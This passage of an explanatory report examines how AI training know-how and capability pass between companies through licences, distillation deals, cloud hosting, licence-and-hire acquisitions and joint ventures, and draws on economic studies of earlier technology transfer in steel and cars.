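The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. According to The Decoder, the earlier contract had ruled this out until 2030. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, limits apply to the computing power behind the resulting models. OpenAI did not publish the limits, but said they were significantly larger than the size of the systems that trained the leading models of October 2025. Microsoft therefore has a reason to build its largest models without OpenAI's methods, and to be able to prove it.

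In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products was still exclusive. Microsoft announced that an amendment in April ended the exclusivity but kept the licence running through 2032. Microsoft can still see everything it could before, but OpenAI can now give other companies similar rights, so more partners could gain access to its weights.

The amendment also removed the AGI clause, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. If so, Microsoft's research rights may now run through 2030, because reaching AGI could no longer end them early.

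### From rights on paper to working knowledge

In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft could carry on OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said. Press accounts from the following year suggest that Microsoft had more trouble getting OpenAI's methods than his statement implied. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had shouted at an OpenAI employee on a video call because he thought OpenAI was too slow to deliver new technology. The story relied on unnamed sources familiar with the call, and OpenAI may have seen it differently.

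The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has seen more of these relationships than any other outsider. In 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information and internal documents. Its 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report omits most of the names, so readers usually can't tell which cloud company did what.

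The documents showed that the partnerships would give the cloud companies direct access to the specifications of leading models and the methods used to develop, test and deploy them. Early in one partnership, a cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two sides might share. One company described its partnerships as "a bridge until our own model is competitive". At a meeting, a cloud company's executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice, through the partnership and through a team of their own. Two licensees with the same rights could therefore learn very different amounts, depending on whether they meant to build their own models.

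At least one partnership provided for employee exchanges, in which some employees would spend most of their time working with the other company. One of the five companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about intellectual property and technology. This is strong evidence that documents and weights were not enough, because the company had a contract that covered intellectual property. Another document described interest in having senior engineers work with the partner on faster models, better fine-tuning and new architectures.

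Microsoft also learned from supplying OpenAI. In 2020 it announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which it ranked among the five most powerful publicly known machines. A cloud company that designs and runs such a machine learns what large training runs require of processors, networks and storage. Microsoft could learn this without OpenAI disclosing any secrets, and Microsoft AI later trained its own models on clusters that Microsoft operates.

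### The models Microsoft built itself

Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview, an early large language model, for public testing in August 2025, two months before the new agreement. It released MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes MAI-Thinking-1 as Microsoft's first reasoning model that was not distilled or fine-tuned from another developer's model.

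Microsoft AI used no text from language models in pre-training and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its web text, to avoid copying existing models. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs. Microsoft AI considered it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was a good result for a model of its size, but Sonnet was not Anthropic's strongest model.

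The next base model, MAI-Base-2, was much larger. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, reports that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days in August and September 2026. Suleyman told staff in October that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had used a quarter as much computing power.

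In November Suleyman published the model's score on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower scores are better. Both companies' models use the same tokenizer, so their scores are directly comparable. The table's figures come from Faisal (2026), *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. The last column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, $e^{-\text{score}}$, assuming the companies used natural logarithms.

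| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model behind recent mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 47% |

Suleyman now placed MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker claim than the one in October. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Microsoft had therefore come close to the base of a recent OpenAI model, but not to OpenAI's best. A base model's score is also weak evidence of how good the model will be after reinforcement learning.

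Microsoft's finished models are harder to rank. The company announced seven more at its Ignite conference in November, including MAI Code 2, a model for its GitHub Copilot coding assistant (gen-ai.news, *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026*, 2026). Microsoft claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's performance for 5% of the cost, according to *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026). Aleinikov also describes a "cliff" in the model's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding test, so the 96% may not carry over to other work.

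### How much the licence taught Microsoft

After the June releases, HotHardware concluded that OpenAI had "effectively helped train its biggest rival". The order of events makes this plausible but is weak evidence about methods.

Microsoft was slow to release a reasoning model despite its research rights, which suggests that such rights are not enough to teach a company how to build one. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek, which had no licence, released R1 four months later, while Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 21 months after o1. But the comparison with DeepSeek is not a fair test of the licence. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of having extracted its models' hidden reasoning, and Microsoft spent much of the period under a contract that restricted its own AI ambitions. Microsoft also had little need for a rival to OpenAI's models, because it could already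 sell them.

Microsoft moved fast once it had the freedom and a reason to compete. It released MAI-Thinking-1 eight months after the October 2025 agreement and finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 about four months after that. OpenAI's methods may have helped, but Microsoft's money, processors and staff hired from other AI companies, including Suleyman, would have helped too.

Microsoft AI's technical report cites public sources for much of the design. It credits Google's Gemma 3 for the attention layers, Nvidia for a way of compressing data before sending it to the experts, and Alibaba's Qwen team, among others, for the method of balancing how much each expert is used. These credits show that public knowledge covered a large part of the architecture, but they don't rule out the use of confidential OpenAI methods, which Microsoft could not have published.

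Suleyman's claim about computing power offers a different kind of evidence. If Microsoft matched GPT-5.6 Sol's base with a quarter of the computing, it cannot simply have copied OpenAI's recipe, which would have saved nothing. Some of the gain may come from training later. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress cut the computing needed for a given result 7.5-fold in about two years. If OpenAI's model was half a year older, this would account for a factor of

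$$7.5^{1/4} \approx 1.7,$$

and leave a factor of about 2.4 for Microsoft's own improvements. The estimate is rough, because Microsoft has not published how it counted either company's computing and a base model's quality is hard to reduce to one number.

But Suleyman said the comparison rested on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider story. An ordinary customer can't test the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol or find out how much computing it took. Microsoft could measure its own progress against both, which would help it decide whether to improve its recipe or buy more processors. This is the clearest public example of know-how from the partnership helping Microsoft's own models, although Microsoft may have learned only how good its recipe had to be, not how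 to improve it.

The evidence as a whole suggests that Microsoft learned a good deal from the licence about infrastructure and about where the frontier was. It may also have learned much of OpenAI's recipe, but nothing public proves that. The late arrival of MAI-Thinking-1 suggests that a licensee with rights to methods does not become a developer until it builds a team to use them.

### Apple's purchase from Google

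Apple bought capability more directly, through a multiyear deal announced in January 2026 to base its AI models on Google's Gemini. DeepLearning.AI's *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects the reported terms, which neither company has confirmed in full. Under those terms, Apple pays about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion weights that Google modified to run on Apple's servers. The companies reportedly wrote the deal as a cloud computing contract, not a licence.

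The Information later reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* explains that Gemini writes out its reasoning along with its answers, and Apple trains the smaller models on both. Some of these models are small enough to run on a phone. Because Google consented to this distillation, it is an ordinary use of what Apple bought.

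Apple's $1 billion a year is roughly 3,500 times the cost of a training set of 800,000 long solutions, which would be about $282,000 at the list prices of leading models. The money buys permission, a modified copy of the model and the right to use the results in Apple's products. It may also cover computing on Google's machines, so the $1 billion is not the price of the right to distil alone. It still shows that a company with plenty of money would pay far more for lawful access than harvesters pay for answers.

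Apple announced the resulting models, the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, in June 2026. Two are for devices and three are for servers. Apple's research post, quoted in MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, described them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". According to MacStories, Apple trained the server models by reinforcement learning on proprietary data and then refined them with data from Google.

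Apple vice president Amar Subramanya called the company's new foundation models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", as DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports. AppleInsider's *Apple's new foundation models don't contain a drop of Gemini* adds that users never touch Google's code. Both statements could be true even if Apple's models gained a lot from Gemini, because a distilled model can get much of its ability from its teacher even when its code and weights are entirely new.

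How much Apple gained from Google depends partly on who trained the model it started from. According to Apple's research post, quoted in 9to5Mac (2026), all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialised them. That phrase leaves open whether Apple or Google trained the foundation. If Apple did, Gemini contributed mainly training text, whereas a foundation from Google would mean that Apple also inherited a large part of the pre-training.

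Apple published no benchmark results at the launch, so outsiders could not compare the new models with Gemini or with Apple's earlier ones. Apple did say that people preferred the new models' answers to those of the previous generation. Beating that generation would be a modest test of such an expensive teacher model, given that Apple had postponed a planned Siri update in 2025 because the software was not good enough.

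Apple's engineers have probably learned a lot about distillation and fitting large models onto small devices. They can also inspect Gemini's architecture. The reported terms don't give Apple the records of Google's training data or its failed experiments, and a company that can buy each new version of Gemini has less reason to work out how Google made it. Google's engineers may have passed on more in person, since the companies call the work a collaboration, but neither has said how closely their teams worked together.

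### What cloud hosts can see

A cloud company that sells another developer's model often has to load the weights onto its own processors. Even if its staff never open the files, the host learns facts that outsiders struggle to estimate. It can tell roughly how many weights there are from the memory they occupy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte. The host can also see how many processors each copy needs and how fast it answers, which together give a good idea of how many weights the model uses for each token.

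A host that also invests in its partner may learn much more. The FTC found that at least one cloud company could see customer numbers for its partner's own API and weekly revenue figures. One agreement required the exchange of financial and performance data. Another cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs. A host can use this information to judge which products sell and how many data centres to build, but cannot learn how to train a model from it.

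Some hosts also work with the developer on chips. Anthropic helps Amazon develop its Trainium processors. To design a chip for a model, the host needs to know which calculations take the most time and how data moves between them, so the work reveals a good deal about the model's architecture and software. At least one participant estimated that such cooperation had improved the performance per dollar of the cloud company's chips.

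The FTC also found that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and intended to train its own models on them. The company wrote that the data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of good training data. The FTC's report discusses the plan in its coverage of resources that partners may share, so the developer may well have agreed to it, in which case it is not leakage.

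Most of what these contracts forbid remains secret, because the companies have not published their full hosting agreements and the FTC redacted many of the relevant passages in its report. The terms for ordinary customers are an unreliable guide, because a large host can negotiate permission to do things that ordinary customers must promise not to do. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to models, training methods or source code, in some cases with rights to test or sell the technology.

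Technical barriers can limit what a host learns without requiring trust in its promises. Apple runs part of its own AI service on Google Cloud, and 9to5Mac reports that its protections there include confidential computing and attestation. Confidential computing encrypts data in memory so that the host's staff can't read it. Attestation is a cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. For the most sensitive components, Apple requires proofs that trace back to at least two independent vendors, so that a single compromised vendor can't misrepresent which software is running.

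Apple uses these protections mainly for its customers' data, but a developer could protect weights in much the same way. The host would still see how much memory, electricity and time the model used. The host would also find it harder to speed up the model, because its engineers often need to inspect the software to do that.

A developer that owns a cloud service can avoid the problem by hosting its models itself, as Microsoft does with its licensed MAI weights. Microsoft's customers will see much less of its models than Microsoft was entitled to see of OpenAI's.

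## Licences that bring staff with them, and joint ventures between AI companies

A company that lacks the team to use a start-up's methods can license the technology and, in the same deal, hire the engineers who built it. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia have done this since 2024. The start-up survives, still owns its technology and can license it to others.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Engineers who change employers normally have to keep the old employer's secrets, and a new employer that uses those secrets risks a lawsuit. A licence from the old employer removes that risk for everything it covers. The engineers make the licensed material usable, because they know why the code looks the way it does and which experiments failed. These deals are meant to transfer know-how, so the transfer isn't leakage.

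| Deal | Date | Price | What the buyer licensed | Staff who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | about $650 million | language models | most of about 70 |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | about $2.7 billion | language-model technology | about 30 of 130, including both founders |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | about $2.4 billion | part of its programming-tool technology | about 40, including the chief executive |
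| Nvidia–Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion | chip technology for running models | most of the team |
| Nvidia–Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion | software for building models | 109 received offers |

The buyers or sellers announced the first four deals, but the prices of the first three come from press reports. The count for Groq comes from Fortune (2025). Groq named only its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, among those leaving. Newspapers put the price of that deal at $20 billion, while Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* gives $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. Pay promised to the new employees could explain the difference, since companies usually book it separately. The Poolside terms come from a letter to its investors that journalists obtained.

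OpenAI had been negotiating to buy all of Windsurf for about $3 billion. The deal fell through, reportedly partly because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology might have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology too.

### What Nvidia bought from Poolside

The Poolside deal is the closest of the five to a sale of training know-how. Poolside makes models that write software, and its Laguna models have open weights, so Nvidia could already download them for free. Nvidia paid for Model Factory, the internal system Poolside used to build them, and for access to the people who ran it.

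LabIndex's *Poolside* describes parts of Model Factory. One tool, AutoMixer, chooses the proportions of different kinds of training data. Another part runs asynchronous reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in which some processors keep generating attempts while others update the model. Poolside used the system to train on more than 30 trillion tokens with up to 6,144 Nvidia H200 processors, about the same scale as Microsoft AI's pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1.

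Several of Poolside's training methods are public. Anyone can use Muon, the method Poolside uses to turn errors into changes to the weights, and the Chinese company MiniMax published CISPO, the rule that Poolside's reinforcement learning follows. A competent team could rebuild both from the papers, but it couldn't get from them software whose parts already work together on thousands of processors, or Poolside's record of which data mixtures failed.

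Poolside had fewer than 115 people in engineering and research, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). If Nvidia's 109 offers went mainly to them, it was trying to hire nearly the whole group. The three founders are staying. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* reports that the engineers will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. Nvidia has built models for years, so it probably needed improvements to its training recipe more than a recipe to start from.

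Poolside sold because it couldn't raise enough money for computing power, not because of the quality of its methods. At the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 processors, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Know-how is worth less to a company that can't afford the processors to use it than to Nvidia, which makes them.

### What the prices say about people

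Nvidia's accounts for the Groq deal offer the best public evidence of how a buyer divides such a price. Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion for the technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the things a buyer can identify and list. It described the goodwill as "primarily attributable to the workforce and future development of the licensed technology". On those figures, goodwill made up

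$$\frac{14.4}{14.4+2.5} \approx 85\%$$

of the value. It would be a mistake to conclude that 85% of Groq's know-how was in its engineers' heads. Accounting rules don't allow a company to list a workforce as a separate asset, so it goes into goodwill along with anything else the buyer overpaid for. Nvidia also valued the technology at what it would cost to recreate, which may be far less than Nvidia expects to earn from it. And Groq designs chips, so these figures concern knowledge of how to run models quickly rather than how to train them.

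The price per person works out to about $9 million for Inflection, $55 million for Poolside (if everyone accepted), $60 million for Windsurf and $90 million for Character.AI. These figures vary too much for headcount to explain the prices. Much of the money in the Character.AI deal was probably for Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind almost all language models. After the deal, Google made him one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

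The labels in the contracts are no better guide. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $620 million for the licence and only $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. That twentyfold difference is a poor measure of what the models were worth relative to the team, because Microsoft already had OpenAI's stronger models and put Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business. TechCrunch reported a more informative split for Windsurf, in which about half of Google's $2.4 billion went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired.

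After its engineers left for Nvidia, Groq still had its patents, its cloud service and the right to sell more licences, but Dina reports that a funding round in August 2026 valued it at $3.5 billion, about a fifth of what Nvidia had paid. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, give a plausible reason: a licence to Groq's technology is worth much less to other companies now that the people who would have improved it work for Nvidia.

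Poolside's valuation suggests the opposite. In *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, 杨 cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia also invested $1 billion in the company at a valuation of $12 billion, excluding the licence fee. Forkast puts the previous valuation at $3 billion. On these figures, Poolside's valuation quadrupled while it lost most of its engineers. But Nvidia set the new valuation itself in the same deal, so it is much weaker evidence than one set by independent investors.

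### Other reasons to pay

Buyers may choose this kind of deal to avoid merger review. American law requires companies to notify regulators before large purchases of shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, which would explain why "non-exclusive" appears in all five deals. Warren and Blumenthal allege that Nvidia structured the Groq deal to escape review. If so, part of the $17 billion was for speed and certainty, and a buyer would have been willing to pay that part even if the engineers added nothing to the licence.

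Investors also have to agree to the staff leaving. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027, so the licence fee serves much the same purpose as the price in an ordinary takeover. Google's money also bought out the existing investors in the Character.AI deal.

Nvidia may also have wanted to keep Groq away from its rivals. Warren and Blumenthal cite a Reuters report that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips for some of its work and that its talks with Groq ended after Nvidia's deal. Investors had valued all of Groq at $6.9 billion three months before Nvidia agreed to pay more than twice that for a licence and part of the staff. The engineers' knowledge probably doesn't account for the whole premium.

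Nvidia had another motive for its deal with Poolside, which was to sell more processors. Good open models create more buyers for its processors, so Nvidia could profit from Poolside's know-how even if it gave the resulting models away. A company that depends on selling access to its models could not.

### What regulators concluded

European regulators looked most closely at the Inflection deal. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger but had no power to act because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission took a similar view and dropped the matter when the member states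 that had referred it withdrew their requests.

These rulings support the view that a team's skills are a large part of an AI company, since the licence alone would not have made the deal a merger. None of the three authorities found that the deal broke the law.

American authorities have opened inquiries, including one by the FTC into the Inflection deal, according to press reports. Warren and Blumenthal point to a federal rule that requires regulators to ignore any device adopted to avoid merger law and to judge a deal by its substance. They cite no American ruling that applies this rule to a licence-and-hire deal. Nvidia's accounts may help their case, because a company records goodwill when it acquires a business but not when it buys an asset. But accountants and competition lawyers define a business differently, so the accounts don't settle the question.

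### From the hires to new products

If staff carry know-how that documents leave out, buyers should be able to quickly use what they licensed. On 16 March 2026, less than three months after its deal with Groq, Nvidia announced a processor that used Groq's technology. Four months after its deal with Windsurf, Google launched Antigravity, a programming tool from a team that included the people it had hired from Windsurf. In both cases the engineers had already built a working product and were adapting it for a richer employer.

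Microsoft took much longer. It hired the Inflection team in March 2024 and released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, 17 months later. For most of that time, its contract with OpenAI limited what it could attempt, and a large model takes longer to prepare than a programming tool. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that a hired team can start training leading models at once. The engineers bring their experience, but they still need data, processors and software that suits the new employer's machines.

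### Joint ventures that sell and install models

A joint venture is a company that two or more firms own together. AI developers have formed several, mainly to help other businesses use their models. Like licence-and-hire deals, these ventures bring together people from different companies, but the people who train the models stay with the developer.

OpenAI and SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, launched SB OAI Japan in November 2025, and each owns half of it. The venture sells Crystal intelligence, a package of OpenAI's business products and support for Japanese companies. SoftBank contributes its network of corporate customers. It also tries the package in its own businesses first and shares what it learns with the venture.

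Two larger projects followed in May 2026. OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company with private-equity firms led by TPG and kept majority control. It also agreed to buy the consultancy Tomoro, which would bring about 150 engineers. Anthropic formed a services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to install Claude in mid-sized businesses. The investment firms own or advise many companies that could become customers.

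The partners have not published their full contracts, so the last two columns of the table are partly inference.

| Venture | Who supplies the model | Who supplies staff | Where the weights sit | What the partner can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB OAI Japan | OpenAI | OpenAI and SoftBank | not disclosed | how to adapt and sell AI to Japanese companies |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI | OpenAI and Tomoro | not disclosed, probably with OpenAI or its cloud hosts | which jobs AI can do in the investors' companies |
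| Anthropic's services company | Anthropic | the new company, with help from Anthropic's engineers | not disclosed, probably with Anthropic or its cloud hosts | the same, for Claude |

The partner can do all of this work through an API, without holding the weights. Like customers who work with a developer's engineers on site, the partners become good at deployment but learn little about training.

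Governments sometimes want a model to run in their own country, which can change where the weights are stored. In September 2025 the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public agencies. It is a partnership, not a jointly owned company. They planned to run the service in Germany through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's cloud technology. Delos's machines would presumably have to hold a copy of the weights, so Delos could learn roughly what other cloud hosts learn about a model's size and running costs. Whether its staff could open the files depends on terms the companies have kept secret.

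SoftBank is probably the partner with the most to gain from what it learns, because its subsidiary SB Intuitions trains a family of Japanese language models called Sarashina. SB Intuitions could learn from SB OAI Japan which tasks Japanese companies will pay for and where OpenAI's models fail at them. Unless the contract forbids it, SB Intuitions could turn that knowledge into tests and training tasks for Sarashina without copying any answers from OpenAI's models. This would help it decide what to train Sarashina to do, but it would still have to work out its own training recipe.

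Knowledge also flows back to the developer. OpenAI's engineers see in detail how an insurer or a factory does its work, including exceptions that aren't in any manual. A developer that has installed its models in hundreds of companies will know of many realistic tasks to use in reinforcement learning. Customers' contracts may stop it from training on their data, but its engineers will still remember what they learned about the work. In these ventures the developer may well learn more that is useful for training than its partners do.

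## What studies of earlier licences and joint ventures measured

Outsiders have not been able to measure what partners learned from AI licences and joint ventures, because the deals are too recent and their contracts are too secret. Economists have measured this in older industries such as steel and cars, in one case over four decades. They also have a theory of why know-how is so hard to sell.

### Arrow's paradox

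Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free.

Revealing the information would not harm the seller if the seller could still control its use. Arrow doubted that any law could give a seller that much control, because an item of information is hard to define and to distinguish from similar ones. A buyer who can't inspect the information might pay the average value of earlier purchases of the same kind, and so overpay for some items and pass up others. Arrow also noted that information escapes without any sale, because anyone who uses it productively reveals part of it and employees spread it when they change firms.

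The paradox is a bigger problem for know-how than for capability. A customer can try a model for a week and find out how good it is without learning how to train it. But once OpenAI has explained a training method well enough for Microsoft's engineers to judge it, they know the method.

### Arora's model of a licence

Firms do sell know-how, so they must have ways around the problem. An inventor with a patent can show the invention to a buyer, who still cannot legally use it without permission. Arora and Ceccagnoli (2006), in *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms’ Incentives for Technology Licensing*, also describe a model by Anton and Yao in which the inventor has a secret but no patent. If the buyer sees the secret and refuses to pay, the inventor can threaten to reveal it to others, who would then compete with the buyer.

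Tacit knowledge is harder to sell, because the seller has to teach it and a court would struggle to judge whether the seller taught it well. Arora (1995), in *Licensing Tacit Knowledge*, showed that a simple contract can still work if the seller combines the know-how with patents. Staged payments make this possible. Suppose that a chemical process has these values to a buyer (the numbers are invented):

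| What the buyer has | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither patent licence nor know-how | $0 |
| Patent licence only | $4 million |
| Know-how only | $3 million |
| Both | $10 million |

Teaching the know-how costs the seller $1 million. The buyer pays $3 million at signing and owes another $5 million after the teaching. If the buyer doesn't make the second payment, the seller can cancel the patent licence.

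A buyer who has learned the process would lose $7 million by giving up the licence, so it pays the $5 million. If the seller skips the teaching, the licence is worth only $4 million and the buyer lets it lapse. The seller would then have saved $1 million and lost $5 million, so it has good reason to teach. In general, the second payment $P$ has to satisfy

$$V_{\text{patent}} - V_{\text{neither}} < P \le V_{\text{both}} - V_{\text{know-how}},$$

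which here means more than $4 million and at most $7 million. If the buyer paid all $8 million at signing, the seller would have no reason to teach. If the buyer owed all of it at the end, it would do better to keep the know-how and abandon the licence.

The contract works only because the patent and the know-how are worth more together than separately. If the know-how alone were worth $6 million, the upper limit would fall to $4 million and no second payment would satisfy both conditions. A seller can also use something other than a patent. Arora's *Contracting for tacit knowledge* examined Indian data and found that tying the sale of other inputs to a licence may make the transfer of know-how more efficient.

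An AI developer can often withhold its next model, which gives it leverage over a partner that depends on new models. That leverage weakens as the partner learns to build its own. The example also leaves out the risk that the buyer becomes a competitor. A seller facing that risk might prefer to teach badly, even if it loses the second payment.

### The cost of teaching a willing recipient

Transferring know-how costs money even when the seller wants to teach it. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, studied the cost of moving manufacturing know-how between plants in different countries. Teece defined this cost as the value of all the resources needed to make the transfer succeed. It would be close to zero if moving know-how were as cheap as sending a document.

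Transferring technology faster costs more. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (2008), Teece estimated how much costs rose as schedules got shorter, using data on 20 international projects in which companies built plants abroad with American technology. The estimates are elasticities, so a value of 1.5, for example, would mean that finishing 10% sooner cost about 15% more.

Teece measured only the effort that went into successful transfers, not how much the recipient could do afterwards. The measure is still directly relevant to leakage, because a licensee that tries to learn more than the seller means to teach has to do much of the transfer work without the seller's help, and will probably spend more or take longer.

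### How quickly rivals find out

Know-how also reaches rivals that have no licence, so the value of a licence depends partly on how soon a rival would have learned the same things without one. The economist Mansfield studied 100 American firms in a 1985 paper. He found that rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

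These averages measure when rivals had the information, which may be long before they could use it. A rival can know how a jet engine works and still be unable to make one. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced citations to scientific papers, which comes closer to measuring use. The typical delay before one firm's science reached another was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These delays should be longer than Mansfield's, because a citation appears only after the citing firm has done its own work and written it up.

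Some of the leakage happens when engineers talk to each other. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, notes that much specialised know-how is unpublished. An engineer who needs it must develop it or ask someone who has it, and the people most likely to have it often work for competitors.

AI know-how may spread faster than the averages Mansfield found. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months, though perhaps with help from OpenAI's own models. If a method will become public within a year, a licensee that learns it today gains at most a year's lead.

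### Steel plants with and without Soviet training

The clearest evidence on what training adds comes from China. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build industrial complexes that duplicated Soviet factories. It promised modern machines, blueprints, and experts who would spend about three years in each plant teaching engineers, supervisors and technicians. The machines and experts almost always arrived late. In July 1960, as relations broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped all deliveries.

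Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the programme's 304 steel plants for four decades. When Soviet help stopped, 98 plants had received both equipment and training and 91 had received only equipment. The other 115 had received neither and continued to use older Chinese machines.

Which plants received equipment and training depended largely on luck. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all supposed to copy the same furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The experts arrived late, partly because their translators needed more time to learn Chinese, and had to go home after training only the workers at Baotou. Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups of plants had similar output, productivity and staff before the transfers, and that their performance had followed similar trends.

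In simplified form, they estimated

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \theta_t + \beta_\tau E_i + \gamma_\tau K_i + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is the logarithm of plant $i$'s steel output in year $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ covers lasting differences between plants, $\theta_t$ covers events that affected every plant in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever is left over. $E_i$ is 1 if the plant received equipment, and $K_i$ is 1 if it also received training. So $\beta_\tau$ is the effect of the equipment $\tau$ years after the transfer, and $\gamma_\tau$ is what the training added.

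Equipment alone made no clear difference to output in the first two years. By the seventh year, plants that received only equipment produced 12.0% more than plants that received nothing, but this advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also received training produced 7.9% more than the equipment-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 years and 48.7% more after 40, with similar numbers of workers and similar amounts of coke and iron. The 40-year difference works out to an average gain of about 1% a year.

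By the late 1960s the Soviet machines were obsolete, and the trained plants were better at replacing the technology. Soviet experts had shown them how to check the composition of molten metal in two minutes instead of 50, maintain the furnaces, and set up laboratories to look for better methods. The trained plants were much more likely to adopt continuous casting, a newer way of turning molten steel into solid slabs. The equipment-only plants were no more likely to adopt it than plants that had received no Soviet help.

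Firms in the programme's other industries showed the same pattern. In 1985, those with both equipment and training had 41.5% higher value added than those with equipment alone, which did no better than firms that had received neither.

The study can't show what training would have been worth on its own, because no plant received training without equipment. Part of the training was ordinary education in mathematics, physics and chemistry, so the gains don't all come from knowledge of Soviet methods. Plant managers had reasons to exaggerate their results, although Giorcelli and Li relied on internal reports that other people in the industry checked. China was largely cut off from Western suppliers until 1978. An AI company that holds a model's weights but gets no training can still read published papers and hire experienced people, so the lack of training should hold it back less than it did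 an isolated steel plant.

### What Chinese carmakers learned from foreign partners

For decades, foreign carmakers could produce cars in China only through joint ventures with Chinese companies, and could own no more than half of each venture. The Chinese government expected the ventures to bring in technology. In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) used surveys of car owners from 2001 to 2014 to study whether the technology reached the Chinese partners' own cars.

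Bai and colleagues looked at what each car was relatively good at. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with FAW made cars that used little fuel. If knowledge had leaked, Brilliance's own cars should have been relatively strong in their engines and FAW's in fuel economy. The researchers could not simply compare carmakers that had foreign partners with those that did not, because the Chinese partners were all state-owned and might have improved at a different rate anyway.

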